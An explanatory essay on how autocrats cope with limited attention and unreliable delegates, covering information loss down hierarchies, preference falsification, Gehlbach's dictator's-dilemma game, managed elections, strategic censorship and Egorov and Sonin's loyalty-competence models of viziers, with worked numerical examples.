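# How autocrats cope with limited attention through delegation, purges and personalist rule

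## Why a ruler with unchecked authority still depends on other people

An autocrat, or dictator, is a head of government whom citizens cannot remove through free elections. Such rulers have been the norm for much of history, and about a third of the world's countries were dictatorships in 2010, according to Frantz and Ezrow's *The Politics of Dictatorship* (2011). Some autocrats answer to a party committee or a junta, while others face no court, parliament or colleague that could overrule them. Even these rulers do not govern alone. The political scientist Paul Lewis, whom Frantz and Ezrow quote, explained in 1978 that modern society and government are too complex for one person to manage, so the dictator has to hand some authority to an elite just below him.

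A ruler with unchecked authority is limited first by time. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs 1964), a paper for the American research institute RAND, assumes that decision-makers have limited time, can consider only so many issues at once and can absorb only so much data about each. Downs meant this to apply to totalitarian states and monarchies as well as democracies. In a hypothetical case, a ruler who works fourteen hours a day, every day of the year, and spends ten minutes on each matter can settle about 31,000 matters a year. If his state has a million officials, and each meets one question a week that a superior ought to settle, 52 million such questions arise each year. The ruler can decide roughly one in 1,700 of them, and he has no time left to find out whether anyone obeyed.

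Other people handle whatever the ruler cannot attend to personally. Here, a delegate is anyone who decides, reports or uses force on the ruler's behalf, from a minister or general down to a village official.

### What delegates supply

A ruler needs delegates for information, judgement, execution and force. These are worth keeping apart because they fail in different ways.

A ruler most obviously needs other people for information, since nobody can personally inspect every province and barracks. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes three long-serving rulers who seem to have lacked it. Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania called a mass rally in December 1989 to display his support, and video shows him surprised by the crowd's anger. Hosni Mubarak of Egypt appeared unaware of his unpopularity the day before he fell in February 2011. Vladimir Putin ordered the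 invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, apparently on poor intelligence about Ukraine's strength and the readiness of his own forces. Egorov and Sonin infer these men's beliefs from their behavior, so the cases are better as illustrations than as proof.

Even a ruler with flawless statistics would need other people's judgement. Someone would have to choose which of a thousand reports he should read in the ten minutes he has, explain what they mean, and settle the ones he will never see. Whoever does this has a share of power, though no constitution mentions it.

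Execution means carrying out a decision, such as collecting grain or building a road. Force means the soldiers and police who make unwilling people comply. Ceaușescu fell after he lost the army's support. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) describes how a crowd of about 100,000 turned on him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force against the population. Within three days he was under arrest, and he was then executed after a summary military trial. A ruler can check a doubtful figure against a second source or overrule bad advice, but once soldiers stop obeying him he cannot enforce his orders, including an order to punish them.

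### The governor and the harvest

What economists call the agency problem is the difficulty of getting a delegate to do what his superior wants when the delegate has his own interests and knows more than the superior. A provincial governor reporting a harvest illustrates both parts of the problem.

Suppose a province harvests 80,000 tonnes of grain. The governor knows this and the ruler doesn't, which is a problem of hidden knowledge. The ruler also can't see whether the governor repaired the canals that year or let them silt up and sold the spare seed, which is a problem of hidden action. Together these problems make the governor's report very hard to interpret. A poor harvest could come from drought or from neglect, and the governor will blame drought in either case.

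Whether a governor understates or overstates the harvest depends on what the ruler rewards. If a province harvests 80,000 tonnes and the ruler takes a fixed share of whatever the governor reports, the governor has reason to report 60,000 and keep the other 20,000. If the ruler instead promotes governors who reach a target of 100,000, the governor will report 100,000. If the ruler then takes a quarter of the reported harvest, he removes 25,000 tonnes, nearly a third of what the province has, while believing that his farm policy has worked.

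Delegation can go wrong even when the governor is honest. Dessein and Holden (2021) model an organisation in which each manager looks after his own part and ignores the effects on the other parts, so those at the top lose some control by delegating even if nobody steals. An honest governor who holds back grain for his own people while the capital starves fits that description quite well.

The natural remedy is to send an inspector, but he is also a delegate who knows and does things the ruler can't see, and he and the governor can split the missing grain. Downs generalised this in one of his "laws", which holds that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another.

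### What happens to an order on the way down

The discussion so far has involved one governor, but in a real state an order goes from ruler to minister to governor and onward, and each person passes on his own version. The economist Gordon Tullock called this "whispering down the lane" in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). *Inside Leviathan*, an Econlib essay on his work, quotes his claim that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message.

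In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson proposed a simple formula for how much of a superior's intentions survive as they pass down a hierarchy. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out and extends it. Let *a* be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate fulfils. If *a* is the same at every step and nobody repairs earlier losses, the fraction that survives from top to bottom of a hierarchy with *n* levels is *a*ⁿ⁻¹.

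When a ruler supervises ten people, each of whom supervises ten more, and so on, an order reaches a million officials after six hand-offs. If each hand-off preserves 90% of the order's intent, about 53% (0.9⁶) reaches those officials. The 90% rate is invented for illustration and wasn't measured in any government.

| Share passed on at each hand-off | After 3 hand-offs | After 6 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
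| 99% | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 7% |

The last column matters because a ruler who wants to know how his order fared must send a question down and wait for an answer to come back up, which doubles the hand-offs. (Strictly, it is the surviving share that shrinks exponentially here. The error can't grow past 100%.)

Flattening the hierarchy only partly helps, because superiors' hours are still limited. If each superior has twenty subordinates instead of ten, the chain is shorter, but each subordinate gets less attention. With five, superiors can watch each one more closely, but reaching a million people takes nine hand-offs. Real hierarchies can also be much taller than seven levels. In *People on People on People*, Light counted 17 layers of leaders in US cabinet departments under Kennedy and 71 under Trump in 2017, though presumably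 few orders pass through all of them.

Information can be distorted as it is passed along even when everyone acts in good faith. Williamson drew on an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's sketch, and the final drawing was recognisably a cat. In similar experiments with spoken passages, Bartlett found that people could be quite satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

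A chain of officials distorts messages more than a chain of volunteers with no stake in them, because officials have motives of their own. Downs argued that officials interpret orders to suit themselves or their departments and slant the reports they send up. With enough levels in between, those at the top may get an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions. These errors all lean towards what the boss hopes to hear, so they don't cancel out as random copying errors partly might. The economist Kenneth Boulding went further in a lecture that Williamson picked up, suggesting that the larger and more authoritarian an organisation is, the more likely its leaders are to operate in "purely imaginary worlds".

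Some economists have disputed this pessimism. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring can stop errors from compounding. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that a long chain sets no limit on an organisation's size if employees cannot tell when a superior is watching. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the first argument because monitoring cannot make a copy more faithful than the original, and the second because it rests on implausible assumptions. But the critics are partly right about rulers, who can correct some errors, while the formula assumes that nobody corrects any. Downs himself thought that those at the top needed duplicate channels and ways around the middle ranks to check for distortion, even though these look wasteful. A ruler who telephones a village head skips five intermediaries, but he can only do so a few times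 a day.

### Why a palace is not a company

All of this also applies to large companies and elected governments, and Downs took many of his examples from the United States. A firm can judge employees by what they add to profit, while supervisors in government have no profit figure and, according to Econlib's summary, fall back on flattery, seniority and popularity. Democratic ministries also lack this market test, so dictatorships differ from them in other ways.

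Svolik points to two features of dictatorships. No independent authority can enforce agreements among the ruler, his allies and the people who carry out repression for him, and violence is always available as the final way to settle a dispute. A company director can take an embezzling deputy to court, even if the deputy has since taken over the firm. Egorov and Sonin point out that a dictator cannot punish a traitor who has overthrown him. Even the worst penalties he threatens can therefore deter only people who think their betrayal might fail.

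The lack of a court also hurts the ruler by making his own promises hard to believe. He may sincerely promise the governor that no harm will come from an honest report of a bad harvest, but the governor knows that no judge will hold the ruler to it. Svolik's power-sharing problem, the conflict between a ruler and the allies he governs with, arises from the same lack of anyone to enforce promises.

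A fallen dictator may be imprisoned or executed, whereas a prime minister who loses an election usually goes home and can run again. People who try to topple a dictator and fail may face the same punishments, so each side has a reason to strike first.

A ruler also needs critics to tell him what is going wrong. In a democracy, newspapers and the opposition tell the head of government about a failed harvest whether he likes it or not, and he doesn't have to pay them. A ruler who punishes critics loses this source of information. The economist Ronald Wintrobe describes a "dictator's dilemma" in which repression makes people hide their views, so the ruler knows less and has more reason to feel insecure. Frantz and Ezrow argue that even advisers, when they depend entirely on the dictator, withhold what he does not want to hear because they fear reprisal.

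### Purges, reshuffles, personalist rule and coups

Rulers commonly purge or reshuffle delegates they distrust. A purge forces people out of the ruling group, whether or not they are also imprisoned or killed, while a reshuffle moves them to other posts within it. The difference can be small in practice, since a defence minister who is moved to fisheries stays in the government but loses control of the army. A ruler also needs other people's cooperation to carry out a purge. Walter Ulbricht tried to strengthen his hold on East Germany through party purges and expulsions, but Frantz and Ezrow note that opposition from other party members limited his success.

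Personalist rule means that appointments, policy and the security services depend on one person rather than on a party, army or other body. The ruler picks his own inner circle. A party may still exist, with offices and congresses, but it has no independent say in who leads or who gets what. Frantz and Ezrow expect most dictators to push in this direction if their colleagues are too disorganised to stop them, so it makes sense to treat personalism as a matter of degree. Even the most personalist ruler needs all four things that delegates supply, though he has more freedom to choose who supplies them.

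A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually with armed support, to remove the ruler. The motives can be ordinary. According to Frantz and Ezrow, Yakubu Gowon's colleagues overthrew him in Nigeria in 1975 because they found him indecisive and he had stopped consulting the Supreme Military Council.

Dictators have most reason to fear insiders. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by nonconstitutional means, and established how 303 of them fell. Insiders removed 205 of those 303, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

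Svolik's 68% excludes rulers who died naturally in office or who left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession, so it is not a dictator's chance of suffering a coup. He also counts any forced removal by an insider as a coup, with or without soldiers. That includes both Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in the Soviet Union in 1964 and the officers' overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana in 1966. But Svolik treats Ceaușescu's fall as a popular uprising, although the army's refusal to shoot did much to bring it about. His classification may therefore understate how often delegates decide a ruler's fate.

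### Deceived or replaced

A ruler's delegates can deceive him or replace him. Either can happen without the other; a well-informed dictator, for example, may still be overthrown by his own guards. But the two dangers are connected, because a ruler who surrounds himself with weak and frightened people to prevent a coup makes it less likely that anyone will tell him the truth.

Researchers can observe coups much better than they can observe officials deceiving a ruler. A coup has a date and usually a winner, so scholars can count coups across countries, though they will miss the plots that a ruler deterred. Successful deceit leaves no comparable record. Archives can show what reached a ruler's desk and what he wrote back, but they show what his officials left out only where a second record survives. Historians can follow a single betrayal from motive to outcome, though usually a memorable one.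 Personnel files record who rose and who fell, but the official reasons in them may be false. Theorists can use formal models to work out what sensible people would do given certain aims and knowledge, but not how often real people do it. Field experiments provide the cleanest evidence of cause and effect, but mostly about how local officials, far below the ruler, respond to complaints.

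## Models of what a repressive ruler can learn

Nicolae Ceaușescu returned to Romania from a visit to Iran on 20 December 1989 and went on television to blame "fascist reactionary groups" for an uprising in the western city of Timișoara, as The Caravan's *Editor's Pick* recounts. The next day he addressed a rally from a balcony in central Bucharest, and the crowd turned on him. The regime had hand-picked the workers in the crowd from the city's main factories, according to The Archive of the Romanian Revolution of December 1989 (2009). In *Scholar Interviews*, from the Center for History and New Media at George Mason University, the historian Maria Bucur says that party secretaries brought people to such rallies from their workplaces, gave them placards and started the chants, while plainclothes secret police moved among them. She says people chanted more the closer they stood to their party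 secretary.

A few minutes into the speech the crowd began to boo, which Bucur says had never happened before. Ceaușescu called out "hallo, hallo", like a teacher with an unruly class, and soon left the balcony. It is still unclear what started the commotion. A Bulgarian correspondent, whose early report appears in The Archive of the Romanian Revolution of December 1989 (2013), blamed tear gas. He said the regime's forces had fired it to keep demonstrators out of the square, and it caused panic among the people already inside. If he was right, the crowd first panicked and then became defiant.

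Ceaușescu had spoken in the same square in August 1968, when he denounced the Warsaw Pact invasion of Czechoslovakia and tens of thousands cheered. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* that it was understandable for him to expect support again. The 1968 cheers may well have been sincere, but a ruler can't learn from cheering whether people like him if they would cheer either way.

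### An old complaint and Wintrobe's version of it

A tyrant makes a similar complaint in *Hiero*, a dialogue the Greek writer Xenophon wrote more than two thousand years ago and which is included in his *Scripta minora*. The poet Simonides tells Hiero, the ruler of Syracuse, that despots are lucky because they hear constant praise and no abuse. Hiero replies that silence is no comfort when he knows that everyone thinks ill of him, and that the praise sounds suspiciously like flattery. He can't easily go and look for himself, because a despot takes a risk whenever he goes somewhere the crowd is stronger than he is.

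*The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe 1998) describes a ruler who doesn't know what people think of him, unlike Hiero, who is sure they hate him. Its example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every available prize for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen. He could not have found out whether they enjoyed the music by threatening or paying them.

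Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma starts from the idea that frightened people hide their opinions, so a more powerful dictator has more reason to be afraid. In a later summary, Wintrobe (2001) argued that because of this insecurity, a dictator cannot stay in power through repression alone and also has to win some real support.

Wintrobe argues plausibly that repression keeps a ruler from learning what people think. But it doesn't follow that the ruler is less safe, because secret police who frighten people into silence can also break up a revolt. Whether the ruler ends up safer depends on which effect is larger, and Wintrobe's verbal argument doesn't show which is.

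### Why the opposition is surprised too

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explains why people hide their opinions and what happens when they stop. He distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from their public preference, which they express in front of others. Preference falsification is expressing a public preference that differs from the private one.

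In Kuran's model, each person decides which side to support publicly by weighing the social rewards and penalties of that choice and the psychological discomfort of pretending. A side can reward him more when it has more supporters. He ignores the effect of his choice on who governs, since one person's voice hardly matters. Someone who dislikes the government therefore keeps supporting it in public while the opposition looks small and switches once the opposition looks large enough, and the people who hate the government most switch earliest.

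In a simple hypothetical case, ten workers stand in a square, and all of them privately want the ruler gone. Two will boo if at least one other person does, and the other eight need to hear two, three, four and so on up to nine people booing first. Nobody boos, because nobody will go first. If one of the two most willing workers then loses his fear and boos alone, the other joins him. Two people booing is enough for the next worker to join, and soon all ten are booing, though their private opinions of the ruler haven't changed. A ruler who knew those opinions would still have missed the danger unless he also knew how many others each worker needed to hear booing first.

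Kuran's historical evidence consists of revolutions that took people by surprise. Louis XVI regarded the French middle class as his strongest base of support on the eve of the revolution it led. A CIA study in September 1977 judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the movement against the Shah, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive it. Flattery can explain a king's mistake but not Khomeini's, so Kuran's explanation covers a case that Wintrobe's does not. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran extended the argument to the revolutions of 1989, writing that East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed.

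These cases can't show how often rulers misjudge their people, because Kuran chose revolutions that nobody expected. A revolt that a ruler foresaw and prevented would not be in his sample.

### A game between a ruler and an opposition

Gehlbach and colleagues turned Wintrobe's argument into a three-step game between a ruler and an opposition. The ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither player knows which. Both start with the same estimate, *p*, of the probability that he is popular.

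1. Both players see a public signal of the ruler's popularity, which is either praise or criticism. A popular ruler always receives praise. An unpopular one receives praise with probability *q*, because some people hide their views, and *q* rises with repression.
2. The ruler decides whether to mobilise the security forces. If he does, he is certain to survive, but he pays a cost. That cost falls with repression, since a police state already has the men on its payroll.
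3. The opposition sees what he did and decides whether to challenge him, which costs it *k*. Holding power is worth 1 to either side. A challenge succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and did not mobilise.

Repression therefore has two opposite effects. It makes mobilising cheaper, which helps the ruler, and it makes praise less informative, which hurts him.

Criticism is simple to deal with in this model. Only an unpopular ruler ever receives it, so both sides know where they stand. The ruler mobilises and the opposition stays at home. Praise is harder to interpret, and both players use Bayes' rule to work out how likely a praised ruler is to be popular:

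*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

Suppose *p* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.5 in each of 100 countries. The ruler is popular in 40 of them and unpopular in 60. If *q* = 0.5, people praise all 40 popular rulers and 30 of the unpopular ones, so 40 of the 70 praised rulers, or 57%, are popular. The opposition would win a challenge against a praised ruler only 43% of the time, which is too low to justify a challenge when *k* = 0.5. It therefore stays quiet, and the ruler does not need to mobilise.

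If repression raises *q* to 0.9, people praise 54 of the 60 unpopular rulers. A praised ruler is now popular in 40 cases out of 94, or 43%. The opposition would win 57% of the time and will challenge any ruler who doesn't mobilise. The ruler must either pay for the security forces, which he may not need, or rely on the 43% chance that the praise is sincere. In the model, this choice is the dictator's dilemma, and it arises when *q* exceeds (*k* / (1 − *k*)) × (*p* / (1 − *p*)), here 0.67.

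Whether the ruler mobilises or gambles depends on the cost of mobilising. The table continues the example with invented costs, given as shares of the value of holding power.

| Chance that people praise an unpopular ruler (*q*) | Chance that a praised ruler is popular | Cost of mobilising | What the ruler does after praise | Chance that he loses power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 69% | 0.90 | Relies on the praise | 0% |
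| 0.5 | 57% | 0.80 | Relies on the praise | 0% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0.65 | Gambles | 42% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 0.30 | Mobilises | 0% |

At *q* = 0.7, mobilising the police would leave the ruler with 0.35, while gambling gives him a 49% chance of keeping everything, so he gambles. He loses whenever he is unpopular and people praise him anyway, which happens in 42 countries out of 100. At *q* = 0.9, he trusts the praise even less, but mobilising would now leave him with 0.70, so he mobilises every time.

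Under mild repression, praise is believable; under moderate repression, the ruler gambles; and under severe repression, he mobilises. The moderate region exists only if the prior probability that the ruler is popular is low enough. Gehlbach and colleagues place Ceaușescu in the moderate region, as a ruler who gambled on professions of support and lost. This is an interpretation of one case, since nobody has measured *q* for Romania or any other country.

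Wintrobe's claim that more repression makes a ruler less secure is partly right. In the example, raising repression from 0.5 to 0.7 puts the ruler in danger, but raising it further to 0.9 makes him safe again, though he must then keep the police on the streets permanently.

### Why mild repression brings no dilemma

The result for mild repression depends on what the opposition believes. The ruler with *q* = 0.5 is still quite uncertain about his popularity, and he is unpopular in 30 of the 70 cases where people praise him. He is safe anyway, because his opponents are just as uncertain and think a challenge isn't worthwhile.

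The ruler might still prefer to be more repressive. At *q* = 0.3, people openly criticise him in 42 countries out of 100, and each time he has to mobilise forces, which is expensive because he hasn't built much of a police state. Averaged over all 100 countries, his position is worth about 0.62 at *q* = 0.3 and 0.76 at *q* = 0.5. It keeps improving until *q* reaches 0.67, then drops sharply because the opposition no longer believes the praise. A ruler who can't build an overwhelming police state does best to stop just short of that point.

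The result also depends on how much the ruler can control people's fear. An earlier version of the work, *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach and Luo 2022), let the dictator adjust punishments finely enough to induce any level of self-censorship he wanted, and the dilemma disappeared. Real secret police forces presumably can't adjust punishments that precisely.

### How a managed election helps

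If nobody believes the praise of a ruler, he needs another way to convince the opposition that he is popular. In a model by Gehlbach and colleagues, he can hold a semicompetitive election, which he manipulates but can still lose. He chooses in advance which opponents may run and where observers may go, and these choices determine how often he would win if he were unpopular.

The ruler does best with an election that he always wins if he is popular and sometimes steals if he isn't. He can't steal it every time, because if he always won, his victory would persuade nobody. With *q* = 0.9, 94 of the 100 rulers receive praise, of whom 40 are popular and 54 are not. Under the best design, all 40 popular rulers win, and so do 40 of the 54 unpopular ones. Half of the winners are then popular, which is just enough to keep the opposition at home. The other 14 unpopular rulers who received praise lose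 the election and then power.

A praised ruler who relies on the election therefore survives in 80 cases out of 94, or 85%, compared with 43% if he just trusted the praise and 70% if he mobilised. But the election has to be more honest where repression is worse, to make up for the worthless praise. At *q* = 0.7 the ruler can steal the election in about 95% of the cases where he is unpopular but praised, and at *q* = 0.9 in only 74%.

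The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a ruler who loses an election can't then call out the army. The paper cites Wojciech Jaruzelski in Poland and Augusto Pinochet in Chile, who lost the support of key allies after electoral defeats and had to step down. Other rulers might well ignore the result, and an election is less convincing if the opposition expects that. Ceaușescu could not have used a managed election anyway, since Romania's ballots carried only official "national front" candidates.

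Elections do not necessarily make a regime less repressive. The journal version, *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025), stresses that manipulating information can allow more repression. A ruler who would otherwise have stopped just short of the drop can go past it and rely on the election for persuasion. According to the 2024 version, this happens when a police state is neither very easy nor very hard to build. Where it is easy to build, a ruler may choose less repression with elections than without them.

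Persuading the opposition is only one possible reason to hold an election. Leventoğlu, Malesky and Wen (2024) count five functions that researchers have attributed to elections under authoritarian rule in *Synthesizing Theories of Authoritarian Elections*. They explain the differences by each model's assumptions about the dictator and about who knows what.

### Letting some bad news into the papers

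Elections are rare and produce a single result, while a newspaper can report a corrupt governor on any day. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin asked why a dictator would allow such reporting. In their model, the ruler wants to know whether his officials are doing their jobs, and he can ask a secret service or let the press report.

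Officials can bribe the secret service like any other inspector, so the ruler has to pay its agents at least as much as a corrupt governor would offer. A free press is much harder to bribe because it draws on many people. But citizens read the same reports, and may learn that others share their grievances and organise against the ruler.

How a ruler weighs the benefits and risks of a free press depends on how much he needs his officials to do their jobs well. A ruler who relies on taxes needs a working economy and therefore competent local government. Oil revenue lets a ruler tolerate bad officials, so he gains less from a free press while running the same risk. The model therefore predicts freer media in dictatorships with fewer natural resources, and the paper reports data from many countries that fit this prediction. But countries with oil differ from others in many ways, so the pattern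 doesn't establish that rulers reason like this.

In Peter Lorentzen's *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014), the ruler can allow a partly free press. The regime lets journalists investigate lower-level officials and varies how much they may publish. As an invented example, suppose that nine of ten governors are corrupt and the censor lets through four stories. Each governor has some reason to behave, because the story about him might be published, but readers can't tell whether there were four scandals or nine. The regime gets better local government without revealing how widespread the discontent is.

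In Lorentzen's model, the regime permits less reporting when social tensions are high, because a few more scandals might then set off an uprising. It may also tighten control of newspapers when people can learn more from the internet, since both sources add to what the public knows. A ruler who follows this policy gets less reporting on his officials just when people are angriest with them. Research on complaint systems and controlled media has tested some of these ideas on real governments.

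### The officials missing from the game

Gehlbach and colleagues, unlike Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, don't include officials who can deceive the ruler. In their game, the ruler and the opposition receive the public signal directly and in the same form, without spending resources to get it. The ruler has one signal to read and one decision to make, so his limited attention doesn't matter. A real ruler learns about discontent mostly from people who work for him, and they may have reasons to hide it.

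In the worked example at *q* = 0.5, the ruler never lost power. People openly criticised him in 30 countries out of 100, and he mobilised each time. If officials collect the criticism but report praise in 12 of those 30 countries, the ruler hears praise in 82 countries. Since 70 of them are safe, he sensibly does not mobilise in any of the 82, even if he knows exactly how often his officials lie. In the other 12, the opposition has heard the criticism for itself, so it challenges him and wins. He loses power in 12 countries out of 100 at a level of repression where he never did in the original model.

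An obvious response is to give the ruler better intelligence. *Calibrating the dictator's dilemma* is a 2026 replication that AI agents wrote and reviewed, so it deserves some caution. It reports that an online appendix to the 2025 article gives the ruler a private signal of his popularity with a fixed level of accuracy. But an intelligence chief chooses how accurate to be, and a ruler who appointed him for loyalty over competence may not get much accuracy anyway.

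The game also ties both effects of repression to a single level of repressiveness, so a ruler who makes mobilising easier always makes praise less informative. A ruler might be able to separate the two effects, for instance by training riot police without punishing people for complaining in private. The opposition is a single player, so the game leaves out Kuran's problem of who goes first.

Egorov and Sonin (2024) defend such simplifications in general. They argue that a game between a dictator and one subordinate describes a dictatorship about as well as a game between one principal and one agent describes a large firm, and that its purpose is to study a particular mechanism. This defence seems fair for the question of what praise is worth. It is less convincing for the decision to mobilise, because mobilising always saves the ruler in this game, whereas Ceaușescu mobilised and still fell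 because the army stopped obeying him.

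## Models of delegation, loyalty and betrayal

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. On the day the army stopped obeying him, Nicolae Ceaușescu lost real authority but kept formal authority, because he still held all his offices. The paper is mostly about companies, but Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president really controls only a small number of the decisions made by the executive branch.

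In their model, which translates easily to a ruler and a minister, the minister studies the possible projects and recommends one. The ruler can study them too. If he does, he picks the project he likes best. If he doesn't, he approves the minister's proposal, because picking blindly would probably turn out worse. The minister then has real authority, although the ruler could have overruled him. A ruler with too many matters to decide therefore approves many projects that he would have rejected with time to study them.

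A ruler can sensibly approve a minister's proposals unread as long as their aims aren't too different. This can even work better than a little supervision. Suppose 100 decisions come up. Each is worth 1 to the ruler if he has studied it, 0.6 if only the minister has, since the minister chooses partly to suit himself, and nothing if nobody has. The minister works less if he expects the ruler to overrule him, so if the ruler studies a fifth of the decisions, the minister studies only four-fifths of them.

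A ruler who studies none of these 100 decisions gets 60 from them. If he studies 20, he gets 20 from those and about 38 from the other 80, for a total of about 58, which is slightly worse than studying none. He has to study many more to do better. If he studies 50, he gets 65, without subtracting anything for the time he spends. The numbers are invented, but Aghion and Tirole also derive these two effects, showing that supervision gives the ruler more control and the minister less reason to take the initiative.

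This applies to finding good projects, not to stealing. When everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with a governor who sells the spare seed, Aghion and Tirole accept the usual view that closer inspection makes people behave better.

They also show that a superior does best with somewhat more subordinates than he can properly supervise. Being overloaded makes his promise not to interfere believable, whereas promising to go and play golf would not, since he could come back early. A company can make a stronger promise by using a contract or charter to give a manager the right to decide. An autocrat can't do this, because nobody could stop him from taking the right back. He may have to rely on being visibly busy, or on a reputation for stepping in only when the stakes are high.

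Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest two measures, which a historian with good archives could try. One is how often a superior overrules his subordinates, although subordinates who know what he will reject may never propose it. The other is whom people court for favours.

### The vizier who can judge a plot

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can get his way, but he can't take his superior's job or sell it to somebody else. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin added this danger in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which Gehlbach calls the first model of the loyalty-competence trade-off. A vizier was a chief minister in Muslim monarchies such as the Ottoman Empire. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists called their work a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for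 precise forecasts.

In one model of delegation, a vizier who is good at judging danger to the ruler is also good at judging when to betray him. In a hypothetical example, an enemy of the ruler asks the vizier to join a plot, and such plots succeed 40% of the time. The vizier receives 5 if he stays loyal. If he joins, he receives 10 when the plot succeeds and 0 when it fails.

A vizier who can't tell which plots will succeed expects 4 from joining one (a 40% chance of 10) and gets 5 for staying loyal, so he stays loyal. But he is of little use to the ruler, because he can report that someone is plotting but not whether the plot is dangerous. The ruler then has to take precautions against every plot or against none. A vizier who can judge plots perfectly joins the 40% that will succeed and stays loyal in the rest. He receives 7 on average, and the ruler falls in 40 crises out of 100.

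The ruler could pay more for loyalty. To keep the able vizier loyal when a plot is sure to succeed, he has to match the enemy's 10. He needs the vizier to tell him which plots those are, so he has to pay 10 every time. Over 100 crises this costs him 1,000 instead of 500, and the additional 500 works out to 12.5 for each of the 40 betrayals it prevents. If he can check afterwards whether a warning was justified, he can pay 10 for true warnings and 5 otherwise, which lowers the total to 700. But once the ruler has prevented a plot, there is little left to check, and if he pays extra for every warning, the vizier will call every plot dangerous.

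Most viziers have imperfect but useful judgement. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) uses a newer version of the model, in which the vizier's judgement is right with the same fixed probability whether or not the ruler is in danger. The table applies that version to the same payoffs.

| How often the vizier judges correctly | Chance of success when he thinks a plot will work | Pay that keeps him loyal | Times the ruler falls in 100 crises, if pay stays at 5 | Times he falls if he pays enough |
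|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 5.0 | 16 | 16 |
| 70% | 61% | 6.1 | 40 | 12 |
| 80% | 73% | 7.3 | 40 | 8 |
| 90% | 86% | 8.6 | 40 | 4 |
| 100% | 100% | 10.0 | 40 | 0 |

If pay stays at 5, the ruler does best with the vizier who is right 60% of the time. This vizier misses 16 of the 40 dangerous plots but honestly reports the other 24. A more accurate vizier misses fewer plots but lies about the ones he spots, so all 40 go unreported. The jump to 40 is sudden because the example assumes that the enemy always offers 10. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the offer varies and only the vizier knows it, so the risk of betrayal rises gradually with his ability.

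### Why the ruler can't just pay more

In Egorov and Sonin's newer model, the ruler chooses how competent his vizier is but not what to pay him. This assumption rules out the solution suggested by the last column of the table, which is to hire the best vizier and pay him well. The trade-off between competence and loyalty is therefore less convincing if real rulers could buy loyalty.

The promise of 10 may not keep the vizier loyal. He has to trust the ruler to pay him after the danger has passed, when the ruler no longer needs him and no court can enforce the promise. The enemy's promise has the same weakness, but the enemy can raise his offer without the ruler knowing. Egorov and Sonin put no upper limit on that offer, so no fixed salary can guarantee the vizier's loyalty.

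Punishment doesn't solve the problem either, because a vizier who judges perfectly never joins a plot that fails. But if a vizier loses 10 instead of nothing when a betrayal fails, one who is right 80% of the time expects about 4.5 from joining a plot he thinks will work, so he stays loyal for a salary of 5. Harsh punishment therefore lets the ruler hire somewhat more capable people, but not the most capable.

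A ruler can also appoint more than one adviser. Egorov and Sonin find that two advisers who must coordinate their betrayal are harder to tempt than one, because each worries that the other will stay loyal. The ruler can then risk appointing more capable people, though he still chooses less capable ones when he has more to lose.

Competence in these models means knowing how weak the ruler is. That gives a ruler reason to fear a capable chief of intelligence, but not a talented engineer. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, gives a reason that covers more kinds of ability. His subordinate does a job, such as running economic policy, and also chooses how loyal to be, which determines the ruler's chance of survival. Someone who does the job well has better prospects under the next ruler and so has less to lose if this one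 falls. Personnel records could help to separate the two explanations. If Egorov and Sonin are right, rulers should prefer mediocrity mainly in posts close to their own security, whereas if Zakharov is right, they should also distrust a good finance minister.

Neither explanation depends on the ruler being vain or a poor judge of people. Both are hard to tell apart from vanity, though, because vain and calculating rulers alike end up surrounded by mediocre men.

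### How allies lose their hold on a ruler

A ruler and his allies have equal reason to fear betrayal by each other. Milan Svolik modelled this in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009). In his model, a ruler governs with allies who together could remove him. He would like more power at their expense and can try to take it, for example by putting his own men in charge of the police. The allies can deter him only by threatening a coup.

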